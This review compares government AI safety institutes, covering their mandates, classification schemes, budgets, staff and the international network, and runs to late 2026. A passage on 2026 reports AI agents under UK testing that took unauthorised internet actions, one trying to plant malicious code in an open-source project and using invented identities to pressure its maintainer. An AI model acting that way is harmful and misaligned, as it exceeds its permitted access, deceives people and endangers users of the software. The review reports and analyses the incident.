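# Comparative Studies of AI Safety Institutes: Mandates, Budgets and the International Network

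## The institutes and the analysts who compare them

An AI safety institute (AISI) is a government-backed technical body that evaluates advanced AI models and researches their risks. It mainly runs safety evaluations, which test what a model can do in risky areas such as cyberattack or biological misuse and how well its safeguards hold. The UK and the US announced the first two institutes in November 2023, and a year later nine countries and the European Union belonged to an international network built around such bodies. Since mid-2024 a small group of authors, most of them at think tanks, has compared the institutes' tasks, powers, budgets and staff, and examined what the institutes might do together.

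Before the institutes existed, officials learned about the risks of a new model mainly from the company that had built it. Mohanty and Bharadwaj (2024), in *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*, describe such briefings as the norm until the UK's Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, where the participating companies committed to independent testing of their latest models. The UK institute's early tests examined whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, supply expert knowledge of chemistry or biology that also has harmful uses, or act on its own in ways that people would find hard to control. They also examined whether users could get around the model's safeguards, known as "jailbreaking" it. Institutes of this kind need companies' consent to run such tests, whereas the EU AI Office, which represents the EU in the network, has legal powers under the EU AI Act.

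### How the institutes spread

In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) trace the AI safety institute model to the UK's Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023 to concentrate its work on the most advanced AI models. The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, the month of the Bletchley summit. The US announced its own institute that month and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Japan followed in February 2024. Araujo and colleagues call these three the "first wave" because the British process leading up to Bletchley heavily influenced all of them and because their work centers on safety evaluations.

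Other governments adapted existing institutions or plans. Singapore designated a research centre, the Digital Trust Centre, as its institute in May 2024. The EU had been designing an institution to govern AI since 2021, well before anyone spoke of safety institutes, and had the resulting AI Office also act in place of one.

At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to cooperate on AI safety science, and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched the network. Germany and Italy signed but were not among the network's ten initial members. The US government confirmed the last of these, Kenya, in September, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). The others were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Kenya and Australia had no institute at the time and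 had not yet said whether they would found one.

The names have since changed. The UK institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. In December 2025, after talks in San Diego, the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK government announced that the UK would coordinate it. In July 2026, UK AISI (2026) listed the same ten members as in 2024. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Germany, which had signed at Seoul, decided to create an institute only on 8 June 2026. The institute began as a "nucleus" inside two existing agencies, one for cybersecurity and one for networks.

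### Six comparisons, 2024 to 2025

Analysts began comparing the institutes early, when most were still hiring. Mohanty and Bharadwaj published their essay with Carnegie India, the Indian centre of the Carnegie Endowment, on 28 June 2024, about five weeks after the Seoul summit. They contrast the British, American, Singaporean and European bodies in a few paragraphs, without stating a method, and then argue that India should open talks on an institute of its own. The essay is more useful as a record of what governments had announced by that month than as a forecast. It claims that Indian industry would probably support an institute because testing capacity could help to counteract burdensome regulation, but it cites no company that had expressed support.

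Two weeks later, Ziosi, Dennis and six colleagues (2024) published *AISIs' Roles in Domestic and International Governance*, a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI), a research group at the University of Oxford. The memo summarises a small expert workshop held under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The workshop covered evaluations, technical standards, dealings with regulators, the handling of classified material and the possibility of regional institutes. The rule probably made participants franker on subjects like classified material, but it also means readers cannot tell whether a given point came from an institute's own staff or from an outsider. The workshop also dealt with roles that institutes *could* play, so the memo is evidence of informed opinion and contains little evidence of what institutes do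 in practice.

Alex Petropoulos wrote the first study with an explicit comparative framework, *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, published in September 2024. It was a publication of the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank then called the International Center for Future Generations (ICFG). Petropoulos combined desk research with semi-structured interviews, which follow a prepared list of topics but can depart from it. He interviewed staff at various institutes and other researchers who study them, but the description of the method does not give their number or names. For each institute, he recorded a "background" (origins, dates, parent body, initial funding) and a "vision" (stated goals, priorities, planned activities, statements by its leaders).

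This framework makes the institutes easy to compare, but half of it consists of what they said about themselves, and Petropoulos warns that stated goals may differ from visible actions. He covered the UK, the US, the EU, Japan, Singapore and France in detail because they were the most advanced, and he drew lessons from them about talent, speed and flexibility. These lessons are plausible guesses about what helped, because he had no comparison group of institutes that had those qualities and still failed, or lacked them and did well.

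In October 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, published the study by Araujo and colleagues. It concentrates on the three first-wave institutes and compares them with the bodies in the EU, Canada, France and Singapore. It reads as a synthesis of public documents, with footnotes that lead mostly to government web pages, company announcements and earlier analyses. This makes it easy to check, but limits it to what governments have put online. On evaluations, Araujo and colleagues could list tests that the UK institute had carried out, but for the US they had to quote a strategy document about what the institute aimed to do, and for Japan a description of its role. The comparison therefore sets the UK institute's completed work against what the other two were meant to do. Araujo and colleagues acknowledge that only the UK had published significant work on concrete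 evaluations, and they call their account a simplified snapshot.

Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, wrote their study later that month to advise the network before its first meeting, in San Francisco in November. They reviewed public statements by the institutes and the responsible officials, and spoke privately with officials. They cover all ten members of the network, the widest range of official bodies in any of the 2024 studies. The private conversations gave them staff numbers and a British budget figure that were not available on a website. Outsiders cannot verify these figures, and officials have some reason to describe a young institute generously.

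Kore and Dhawan wrote *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* in March 2025 for All Tech Is Human, a US non-profit. The article previews a longer report and draws on secondary literature. Writing after the Paris summit of February 2025 and the renaming of the UK institute, they discuss the move from "safety" to "security", which came too late for the 2024 studies.

Their article is not a reliable sole source for claims about the network, though. They wrongly expand IAPS as the "International AI Policy Secretariat". They also credit Allen and Adamson with a list of projects that the network had supposedly launched, including a Joint Evaluation Protocol and a Global AI Incident Database. The CSIS study contains no such list, and could hardly have included one, since it came out before the network had met.

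| Study | Published by | Date | Institutes covered | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohanty and Bharadwaj | Carnegie India | June 2024 | Mainly UK, US, Singapore, EU | Essay, no stated method |
| Ziosi and colleagues | Oxford Martin AIGI | July 2024 | Institutes as a type | Closed expert workshop |
| CFG (Petropoulos) | ICFG, now CFG | September 2024 | UK, US, EU, Japan, Singapore, France | Desk research and interviews |
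| Araujo and colleagues | IAPS | October 2024 | UK, US, Japan; also EU, Canada, France, Singapore | Synthesis of public documents |
| CSIS (Allen and Adamson) | CSIS | October 2024 | All ten network members | Document review and private conversations |
| Kore and Dhawan | All Tech Is Human | March 2025 | Institutes worldwide | Secondary literature |

None of the six studies measures whether an institute made AI safer. Petropoulos says that the network was in its infancy and that outcomes were hard to assess. He came closest to measuring performance by counting the days institutes took to reach early milestones. The UK institute published its first progress report 81 days after its founding, and the US institute hired a head of AI safety after 74 days. The EU AI Office still had no head for its safety unit after more than 104 days. This is a fair comparison of hiring speed, but it doesn't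 show what the people did once hired.

Kore and Dhawan propose measuring five things, including changes in how companies build their models and the use of institutes' findings in regulation, but they do not apply these measures systematically. Time alone may not solve the problem. Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, points out that a company can mention government testing in its own report on a model without disclosing what the testers found or what it changed in response. Outside analysts then cannot compare the model before and after testing.

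### Sponsors and shared authorship

The CSIS study ends with the statement that Microsoft's support made it possible. Microsoft develops AI itself and had joined the consortium of companies and other organisations around the US institute. In October 2024 it also signed a letter urging Congress to give the institute a legal basis. Allen and Adamson cite Microsoft's membership and the letter as signs that leading companies welcome the institutes. They also argue that government testing could help companies win customers' trust, much as crash-test ratings do for carmakers. Nothing in the text suggests that Microsoft shaped these conclusions, but a study with a different sponsor would be better evidence of industry's goodwill.

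The authors also know one another's work well. Araujo and colleagues took their overview table, including activities and funding, from Petropoulos, except for the Canadian entries. Petropoulos had modelled his column describing the institutes' roles on the IAPS study before it was published. He and Claire Dennis, who co-wrote the Oxford memo, are thanked for comments in the IAPS acknowledgements. In August 2024 Araujo co-wrote a paper on international scientific assessments of AI risk with Dennis and Robert Trager, who also worked on the memo. The IAPS study cites both the memo and the Carnegie India essay.

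This is not improper, since the institutes were at most about a year old in the autumn of 2024 and probably few people had studied them closely enough to be useful reviewers. But when CFG and IAPS give the same sum for an institute's funding, it should usually be counted as a single finding. CSIS did its own document review and held its own conversations, so its agreement with them carries more weight.

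### Comparisons since 2025

Later work has mostly been narrower. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) covers two institutes and one question, what they should tell the network's other members, and cites both the IAPS and the CFG studies. Pralle and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, examine the German institute's unsettled scope, legal form and location, using the UK institute as a prominent model. In an opinion article, Wählisch names eleven comparable bodies but takes his lessons chiefly from the UK and the US. One of the eleven is in India, where Mohanty and Bharadwaj had called for an institute two years before his article.

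Wählisch had evidence of how an institute behaves under pressure, which researchers writing in 2024 lacked. In July 2026, AI agents that the UK institute was testing took unauthorised actions on the live internet. One tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to press a maintainer into accepting it. The institute's staff had deliberately given the agents internet access and had not actively monitored them. The staff discovered the behaviour themselves and disclosed it. Wählisch concludes that an institute's own security deserves the same scrutiny as a company's.

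The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2026, is the broadest recent comparison. Its writing group scored the readiness of 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to the end of August. Most of the countries were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical safety and evaluation, which suggests that founding a body is easier than developing its technical capacity. The scores apply to countries rather than individual institutes, and the writing group warns against treating them as a ranking.

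The 2026 project also gives China a larger part in this work, which had largely left it out. The Oxford memo had counted the Chinese AI Safety Network among the bodies that might play an institute's role, but Araujo and colleagues excluded it because they saw little government involvement and little published information. The project's two leaders are Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. Its list of experts and contributors includes staff of Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Tencent, so companies that develop AI took part in this study of government oversight too.

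## How the studies sort institutes by mandate and structure

Three of the 2024 studies classify the institutes, each by a different property. Araujo and colleagues define a type of institute and ask which bodies fit it. CSIS lists functions and checks which members of the network intend to perform them. CFG compares how governments built their institutes and how they approach AI governance in general. The studies reach similar results for the UK, the US and Japan but disagree about the EU AI Office, which tests models and also enforces a law.

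### The IAPS definition

Araujo and colleagues identify three traits of first-wave institutes: they focus on safety, belong to government and are technical. "Safety" here has the narrow meaning used in the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at the 2023 summit. It covers the risks of people misusing or being unable to control the most capable general-purpose models, or specialised systems that could do comparable harm. Agencies that already oversee particular sectors are responsible for AI in those sectors.

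Being part of government helps an institute get access to models. Araujo and colleagues suggest that companies have a reason to cooperate because refusing could bring stricter enforcement. Other government agencies can also give the institute sensitive information that they would withhold from a private body. The institutes' technical character shows mainly in their hiring. The US institute recruited Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models on human feedback, and the UK institute recruited Geoffrey Irving, known for work on having AI systems debate each other so that people can judge their answers.

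The definition of a first-wave institute also excludes any body that is in charge of everything its government does about AI, is a complex bureaucracy, or has regulatory powers. An agency that allocates budgets or decides political appointments needs elaborate procedures to keep its decisions fair and open, and those would slow down a small group of experts trying to keep up with a fast-moving field. Regulatory powers would also draw the institute into political fights over an important industry. These exclusions are partly description and partly advice, and the advice has little support because Araujo and colleagues saw three young institutes without regulatory powers but had no first-wave regulator to compare them with.

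The institutes do research, work on standards and cooperate with others. Evaluations are central because all three kinds of work use them. Researchers design the tests, standards writers can turn good tests into common procedures, and officials in different countries can discuss a model more easily when they share a way of testing it. Beyond evaluations, the UK institute has studied "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting, and the US institute drafted guidance on managing the misuse of powerful models.

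Araujo and colleagues distinguish between developing standards, which means identifying good practice and writing it down as guidelines, and setting them, which means turning those guidelines into rules that people act on and that an authority can often enforce. The UK institute has concentrated on development, for example by releasing its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. It has left setting standards to the AI Standards Hub, which the Alan Turing Institute leads. The EU AI Office is closest to setting standards. It draws up codes of practice under the AI Act, and a company that does not follow a code has to prove its compliance with the law in more burdensome ways. The US institute's parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), plans to shape standards at home and abroad, though Araujo and colleagues concede that NIST had not yet set any for AI safety.

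Araujo and colleagues describe evaluation work as a pipeline, with the UK and US upstream, devising tests and benchmarks, and Japan downstream, adopting them. The Japanese institute had announced that it would do no research and development of its own, and it planned to use other institutes' evaluations through partnerships. Araujo and colleagues thought the EU and Canada might end up in the same position, given their resources, talent and access to the leading companies.

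CFG uses the IAPS role categories but assigns them differently. It lists research and development as the Japanese institute's only role, and it gives the UK institute a role in setting standards. The two studies therefore disagree on whether Japan's institute does research. CFG may simply have used the terms more loosely, since its entry for Japan consists mostly of designing evaluations and studying possible standards.

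### Nine functions and several kinds of host

CSIS lists nine functions, most of which correspond to some part of the IAPS scheme.

| CSIS function | Nearest part of the IAPS scheme |
|---|---|
| 1. Technical research on safety tools | Research |
| 2. Developing and sharing evaluation tools | Evaluations |
| 3. Testing and evaluating AI systems | Evaluations |
| 4. Publishing safety standards and guidelines | Standards |
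| 5. Disseminating research and guidelines to the public | Standards, cooperation |
| 6. Forming consortia of researchers and other experts | Cooperation |
| 7. Promoting international adoption of guidelines | Standards, cooperation |
| 8. Investigating breaches of domestic regulations | Excluded (regulatory powers) |
| 9. Encouraging domestic innovation | Outside the focus on safety |

Most members intended to concentrate on the first seven functions, and only the EU had a regulatory role. CSIS treats this overlap as a strong basis for cooperation. The count probably overstates the agreement, because several of the shared functions are similar. For example, an institute that publishes guidelines will almost certainly disseminate them too. Members differ on enforcement and the promotion of innovation, which affect their relationships with companies more than the shared functions do. Another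 limitation is that the list is based on what institutes intended to do, and they did not always follow those plans.

CSIS found more variety in where governments had put their institutes. The British, American and Japanese institutes are in ministries or agencies concerned with technology and standards. South Korea's is in a government-funded research organisation, the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, and Singapore's is part of Nanyang Technological University. CSIS expects the host to affect each institute's focus and strengths, but does not explain how. It compares only formal position, so it leaves out who actually directs an institute's work, which became important in the US in 2026.

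### New or repurposed, reactive or proactive

CFG first sorts institutes by origin. The UK, US and Japan built new institutes, while the EU and Singapore gave new tasks to existing institutions. A new body can organise itself like a start-up, whereas an older one has expertise and procedures in place but also more bureaucracy. CFG acknowledges that Singapore fits this contrast poorly. It built on a model from 2019, yet by September 2024 it had "red-teamed" a frontier model, or deliberately attacked it to find its weaknesses.

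CFG then links origins to strategy, using a distinction from Righettini's 2011 comparison of data protection authorities in France and Italy. A reactive government gathers information about where the technology is going before committing itself, while a proactive one chooses an outcome and steers towards it. Reacting too late can expose people to avoidable harm, and steering too early can mean preparing for the wrong risks. CFG recommends that governments start reactively and become proactive once they know enough. It sees institutes as a way to make this switch possible, because they collect the information and build the state's capacity to act on it.

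That advice is sensible, but the link to origins is weak. The link holds for the EU, where work on the law came before the safety work, but not for Singapore, whose repurposed institute has no regulatory role.

### Is the EU AI Office an AI safety institute?

The IAPS definition excludes the EU AI Office on at least two grounds, since the Office regulates the whole EU market for AI and has legal powers to do so. But it also does much of what an institute does. It has a unit for AI safety, evaluates general-purpose models as a core activity and works with other institutes. Araujo and colleagues therefore describe it as contemporary with the first wave but distinct from it. CSIS counts it as a full member of the network, with the widest set of functions, and notes that its safety unit will do most of what an institute does.

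CFG argues that the Office is not an AI safety institute. The European Commission designed it to carry out the AI Act and added the duties of a safety institute later. CFG's main evidence is slow hiring. The Office still had no chief scientist or head of its safety unit 104 days after its launch in May 2024. CFG suggests the Office should focus on enforcement and leave risk assessment to a new institution, possibly a "CERN for AI" modelled on the European physics laboratory.

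The underlying dispute is whether testing and enforcement belong in one body. CFG doubts that the Office can win companies' trust while enforcing rules against them. Araujo and colleagues think most governments would do better to keep institutes out of regulation, so that technical staff can work with companies and advise regulators separately. They also ask how institutes would share information about models if one did only research and another was part of a regulator.

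They concede that an agency with both roles might write rules that are technically sounder and better suited to industry. Such an agency also depends less on companies' goodwill. Journalists reported in 2024 that some companies had not given the UK institute the access it wanted, although the institute denied this. Araujo and colleagues suggest that companies cooperate partly because they fear stricter enforcement. If so, voluntary testing depends on somebody having the power to regulate, even if the testers do not.

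The 104-day figure does little to settle this, because a slow appointment may reflect the Commission's hiring procedures, and CFG offers no evidence that the Office's enforcement duties caused the delay. It does support the narrower conclusion that the Office was badly placed to do an institute's work in its first months.

### Three criticisms and the replies

Araujo and colleagues also review objections to the first-wave model, including that its focus is too narrow. Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued that evaluations may not be enough to establish that a model is safe. According to Araujo and colleagues, the researchers said that benchmarks and red-teaming can be manipulated and do not adequately cover bias and unfairness. They added that testing a model in isolation cannot show how it will affect every sector and setting where people use it. Other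 critics, especially American interest groups, complained that the attention to safety would hurt innovation and competitiveness.

Araujo and colleagues reply that institutes could publish their priorities and explain why some problems come first, as NIST did in a plan for AI standards. This is a fair answer to people who want the institutes to cover other subjects, but it does not address the doubt about method, because publishing priorities does not make a benchmark harder to game.

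Another objection is that the institutes duplicate existing organisations. Bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization already write standards. High-income countries had set up all the institutes Araujo and colleagues counted, while China preferred to cooperate through the UN, where developing countries also have a voice. The institutes might also duplicate one another, since most ran general evaluations that were not specific to their own country.

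Araujo and colleagues answer that the older organisations are often slow, and that some overlap gives society an extra safeguard. They also suggest that institutes specialise. Japan and the Netherlands, which matter to semiconductor supply, could work on governing computing power, and the UK and Canada could concentrate on research. They admit that a division of labour would bring complications, particularly between competing countries. Their defence of overlap is plausible for tests, where a second team may find what the first missed, but less convincing for standards, where companies would have to deal with several versions.

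The last objection is that the institutes are too close to industry. They test with the companies' consent, and some of the commitments the testing depends on originated with the companies. Officials may therefore be lenient with the companies, and governments may feel less need to legislate. Araujo and colleagues recommend transparency, and think it safer for an institute to keep to technical work and leave regulation to other agencies. That reply holds only if the institute can publish its findings and other agencies do regulate.

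### New names and changed mandates

When the UK government replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This moved the mandate further from what the Ada Lovelace researchers wanted, but it still fits the IAPS definition. CFG had raised the possibility of a larger change if the Labour Party, which won the 2024 election, kept its promise of binding rules for companies that make the most advanced models. Such rules could strain the institute's relations with companies or back up its voluntary agreements. The matter was still open in October 2026, when *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described the institute as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grew louder.

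In May 2025 the administration was considering renaming the US institute the "Center for AI Safety and Leadership", and an early draft of the announcement left its responsibilities largely unchanged, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a name without the word "safety", the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) kept CAISI within the agency and described it as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and research. CAISI would have no regulatory powers. "We're not going to regulate it," Lutnick said of AI, in a speech quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

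In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie presented the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission. MacKenzie wrote it for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had reason to stress continuity because it had helped lead the October 2024 letter to Congress supporting the institute.

*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that in September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". By October, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

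CAISSI's current mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still broadly matches the IAPS definition. The centre evaluates models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, helps industry write voluntary standards and deals with foreign governments. But Araujo and colleagues understood cooperation as acting as a bridge between governments, companies and researchers, whereas CAISSI's task is to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and secure US dominance of international standards. It also examines rivals' systems for backdoors and foreign influence. The tasks concerning foreign regulation and standards were already on ETCentric's list of CAISI's duties, so they predate the addition of "Super Intelligence" to the centre's name.

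The consortium around the institute changed in a similar way. According to The National (2026), it dropped "safety" from its name in 2026 to reflect goals that now include innovation and adoption. Its six task groups still work on measurement and evaluation.

Araujo and colleagues had expected this interest in innovation to come from newcomers. They suggested that France might use its February 2025 summit to start a second wave of institutes that pursued innovation or the benefits of AI alongside safety. They thought the model might appeal to developing countries, and mentioned discussions in India about health, education and agriculture. They offered this as a possibility and said they had too little information to analyse it.

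The newcomers' names do not support the forecast. In January 2025 France announced a national institute for AI evaluation and security, and India announced an AI Safety Institute. Australia announced its own AI Safety Institute that November. The forecast may still prove right about the newcomers' work, since a name is weak evidence of what an institute does. But it did not include the possibility that a first-wave institute would turn towards innovation after a change of government, as one did.

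### CAISI's independence in 2026

*Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, June 2026) relays a report that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on the capabilities of leading models. Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. That story describes the centre as having stopped publishing its research altogether.

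That description is too broad, because the halt seems to apply mainly to reports on the leading American models. The centre has continued to publish guidance and at least one assessment of a Chinese model. NIST's news list includes CAISSI's draft guidance on evaluating "uplift", the extent to which an AI system improves what its users can do, with comments open until February 2027. It also includes advice on handling incidents during training and testing. NIST's page for the centre features an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, after the reported order.

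Its line of command has also changed. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, director of its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier, around the time the government hired a new director and fired him within days. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

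In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff now reported informally to a White House office. ABC News reported that the centre still had no permanent head. Critics feared that political staff might alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry, while others thought that being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and money. All of these accounts depend on anonymous officials, and none identifies an altered finding.

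Little of this would change how the 2024 studies classify the centre, because it is still a technical government body within NIST and still lacks regulatory powers. Araujo and colleagues had hoped that an institute without such powers would attract less political trouble, but the American case counts against that.

It also weakens their answer to the worry about industry, because that answer relied on transparency. In the autumn of 2026 the administration refused to hand over key documents on its voluntary testing framework, in which CAISSI plays a part, despite a September agreement with the non-profit that had sued for them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross heads.

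## What the budget and staff figures measure

The 2024 studies gave funding figures for most of the institutes, but none of these figures measures what an institute had spent. Some are yearly budgets, some are setup funding (a one-off sum to start an institute), and one is a request that Congress had not yet granted.

| Institute | Amount | Period or kind of money | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | £100 million | "Until 2030" | CFG; Araujo and colleagues |
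| UK AISI | About £50 million | Per year | CSIS |
| US AISI | $10 million | 2024/25 | CFG; Araujo and colleagues |
| US AISI and other federal AI work | Increase of $47.7 million | Requested for fiscal 2025 | CSIS |
| EU AI Office | €46.5 million | Setup funding | CFG; Araujo and colleagues |
| Canada | C$50 million | Five years in CFG; no period in the others | CFG; Araujo and colleagues; CSIS |
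| Singapore | S$50 million (US$37 million) | Setup grant, 2022 | CFG; Araujo and colleagues |
| Japan, France | Unclear | | CFG; Araujo and colleagues |

CSIS found that the more established institutes employed about 20 to 30 people each, most of them technical experts. It also reported, based on private conversations, that the safety unit of the EU AI Office would probably have about 50.

### Where the figures come from

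Araujo and colleagues took their British, American, European and Singaporean figures from CFG, so the two studies count as one source for those sums. Their Canadian figure comes from a speech that Canada's deputy prime minister gave in April 2024.

The British figure of £100 million was repeated without an important detail. The money was originally for the institute's predecessor, the Foundation Model Taskforce, and the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* described it as "initial start-up funding", on top of £900 million for computing power. In its main text, CFG also treats the money as an initial investment, and adds that the government had committed to keep the institute's yearly funding at the 2024/25 level until 2030.

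CFG's overview table combines these two statements as £100 million with "funding secured until 2030", and Araujo and colleagues shorten this to "£100 million until 2030". Readers who see only the shorter version will probably mistake a start-up sum for the institute's entire income until 2030. CFG's table also labels the European and Singaporean sums as setup funding but not the British one, although it also began as setup funding.

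The figure of £50 million a year does not come from CFG but from CSIS's own unnamed sources.

### What the sums come to per year

According to CFG's main text, the institute's yearly funding comes on top of the £100 million in start-up money, so the £100 million is compatible with the yearly figure CSIS reported. The two would conflict if the £100 million had to last from 2024 to 2030, because it would then come to about £17 million a year, a third of what CSIS reported. If the yearly funding was £50 million in 2024/25 and the government kept it there for six financial years, the institute would receive £300 million in addition to its start-up money.

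Later official figures support the CSIS estimate. In October 2025 the institute's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, published research budget plans that included £66 million for the institute in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the following four years (DSIT, 2025). These plans do not cover 2024/25, but they would be hard to explain if the institute's budget had been £17 million a year.

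CFG reports that Canada's C$50 million covers five years, which works out to C$10 million a year, or about US$7 million at the exchange rate CSIS used. CSIS found no period for the pledge and listed it among the "notable exceptions" to its rule that budgets were around $10 million. On CFG's account, Canada's yearly budget is slightly below that norm.

The European and Singaporean sums cannot be converted in this way. CFG reports that the EU found its €46.5 million within existing budgets. CFG expected the funding to be stable because the AI Office is backed by law, but did not know how much more the Office would receive. The sum also covers the whole Office, including the staff who enforce the AI Act, while the 50 people in the CSIS study are only those in the safety unit, so dividing the money by the staff would give a meaningless figure. Singapore made its grant in 2022, two years before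 it designated the Digital Trust Centre as its safety institute, and CFG could not establish how much was left.

The American request is similarly broad. The $47.7 million was for both the institute and AI research, standards and testing under President Biden's executive order of October 2023. CSIS observed that the request, if Congress approved it, would greatly raise the network's average budget. All the extra money would have gone to one member, leaving the other nine no better equipped.

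### How comparable the staff numbers are

The range of 20 to 30 staff does not fit the two best-known institutes well. Araujo and colleagues, writing in the same month as CSIS, put the US institute's staff at around a dozen. The British institute already had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, a figure that excludes non-research staff.

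The counts may differ partly because young institutes were hiring fast and the American one could have grown between them. Still, the evidence for similar staff sizes is weaker than the CSIS summary suggests. If the British institute had about 30 people and the American one about 20, their staff sizes also differed much less than their budgets. These institutes pay for computing power and outside research as well as salaries, so neither figure can be used as a substitute for the other.

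### Similarity or disparity?

From this material CSIS concluded that the institutes were strongly similar in funding and size, with the UK as an outlier. A month earlier, CFG had concluded that there were "funding disparities". CSIS and CFG were describing different parts of the same distribution. CSIS looked for the typical budget and set the British one aside, while CFG compared the UK with the US, which had one of the smallest published budgets.

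The size of the gap between British and American funding depends on the periods compared. CFG compares £100 million for the UK, about $130 million at the CSIS exchange rate, with $10 million for the US, which makes the UK 13 times as well funded. But the British figure is a start-up sum, while the American figure is one year's budget. If the £100 million had to last six years, the UK would have only about twice as much per year as the US. The best comparison available in 2024 was between the yearly figures, $65 million for the UK and $10 million for the US, which puts British funding at six and a half times American funding.

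CSIS and CFG also drew different conclusions from the institutes' funding. CSIS saw their similar funding, size and functions as a strong foundation for international cooperation. CFG thought unequal funding could affect each institute's influence and capabilities, mainly because money helps to attract talent. It expected the UK to remain the network's leader, and thought the US might become a key player if it secured long-term funding or play a smaller role abroad if it did not.

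CFG's description fits the data better. Of the sums that CFG and Araujo and colleagues collected, only the American budget and the Canadian one, once spread over five years, are clearly close to $10 million a year. The rest are larger, one-off or unknown. Cooperation also may not need similar budgets. A small institute may have more reason than a large one to use tests that another institute has paid for, as Japan planned to do. CSIS itself wanted members that contributed more to have a greater say, which suggests that it expected contributions to differ.

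CFG's inference that money brings influence is more doubtful. Some AI companies told CFG that they chose to work with the British institute because it did the best work, not because it came first. This is consistent with money buying quality, but it is anecdotal, and the institute also had strong support from the then prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The US institute had only $10 million, yet its director, Elizabeth Kelly, told CSIS that all the leading developers had committed to work with her staff on testing. Most of those companies are American, which probably gave the institute influence that would otherwise have required a much larger budget.

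### British funding by late 2026

Britain's AI Security Institute has grown since these comparisons. It now reports over 100 technical staff, more than three times the number it reported in May 2024. Its budget rose much less over roughly the same period, from about £50 million to the £66 million planned for 2025/26. In 2024 the institute may have had money for staff it had not yet hired.

The planned budget for 2026/27 to 2029/30 totals £240 million, which DSIT describes as enough to maintain current operations. This is about 0.4% of the department's planned research spending of £58.5 billion. The budget is flat at £60 million a year, a small cut from 2025/26 even before inflation. DSIT warns that its figures are only a guide and may not match what it spends. It reserved the right to move money between years and to take it from programmes that underspend or underperform.

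In October 2026, ahead of the Budget, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute's testing, research and work on technical standards. This followed a summer of security incidents involving AI models during testing. The effect on the institute's yearly budget depends on how long the money has to last. If it is spread evenly over the three financial years from 2027/28 to 2029/30, it would add £40 million a year and bring the yearly budget to £100 million.

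The same package contains other security programmes that are easy to mistake for the institute's funding. HM Treasury listed £165 million for a biosecurity initiative, £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield" and £70 million for a centre that will look for vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. The institute's £120 million is less than a third of the combined £415 million. The biosecurity initiative includes a new laboratory that will get up to £200 million in credits for using AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which are neither public money nor cash. Press totals cover even more. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) reported more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms together, about a sixth of which is for the institute.

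A government reorganisation adds some uncertainty. Computer Weekly reported that the institute will move to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, away from the department that drew up the £60 million plan. A minister confirmed that UK Research and Innovation, the main research funding body, would keep its £9.22 billion budget after its own move to a new department. That matches the amount in DSIT's plan for 2026/27, so the government seems to be honouring at least part of the plan, and the institute's allocation may well survive too.

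### American funding and the House bill

Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the US institute, then called CAISI, for fiscal 2026. CFG reported the same amount for 2024/25, so the large increase requested for fiscal 2025 did not lead to a lasting rise.

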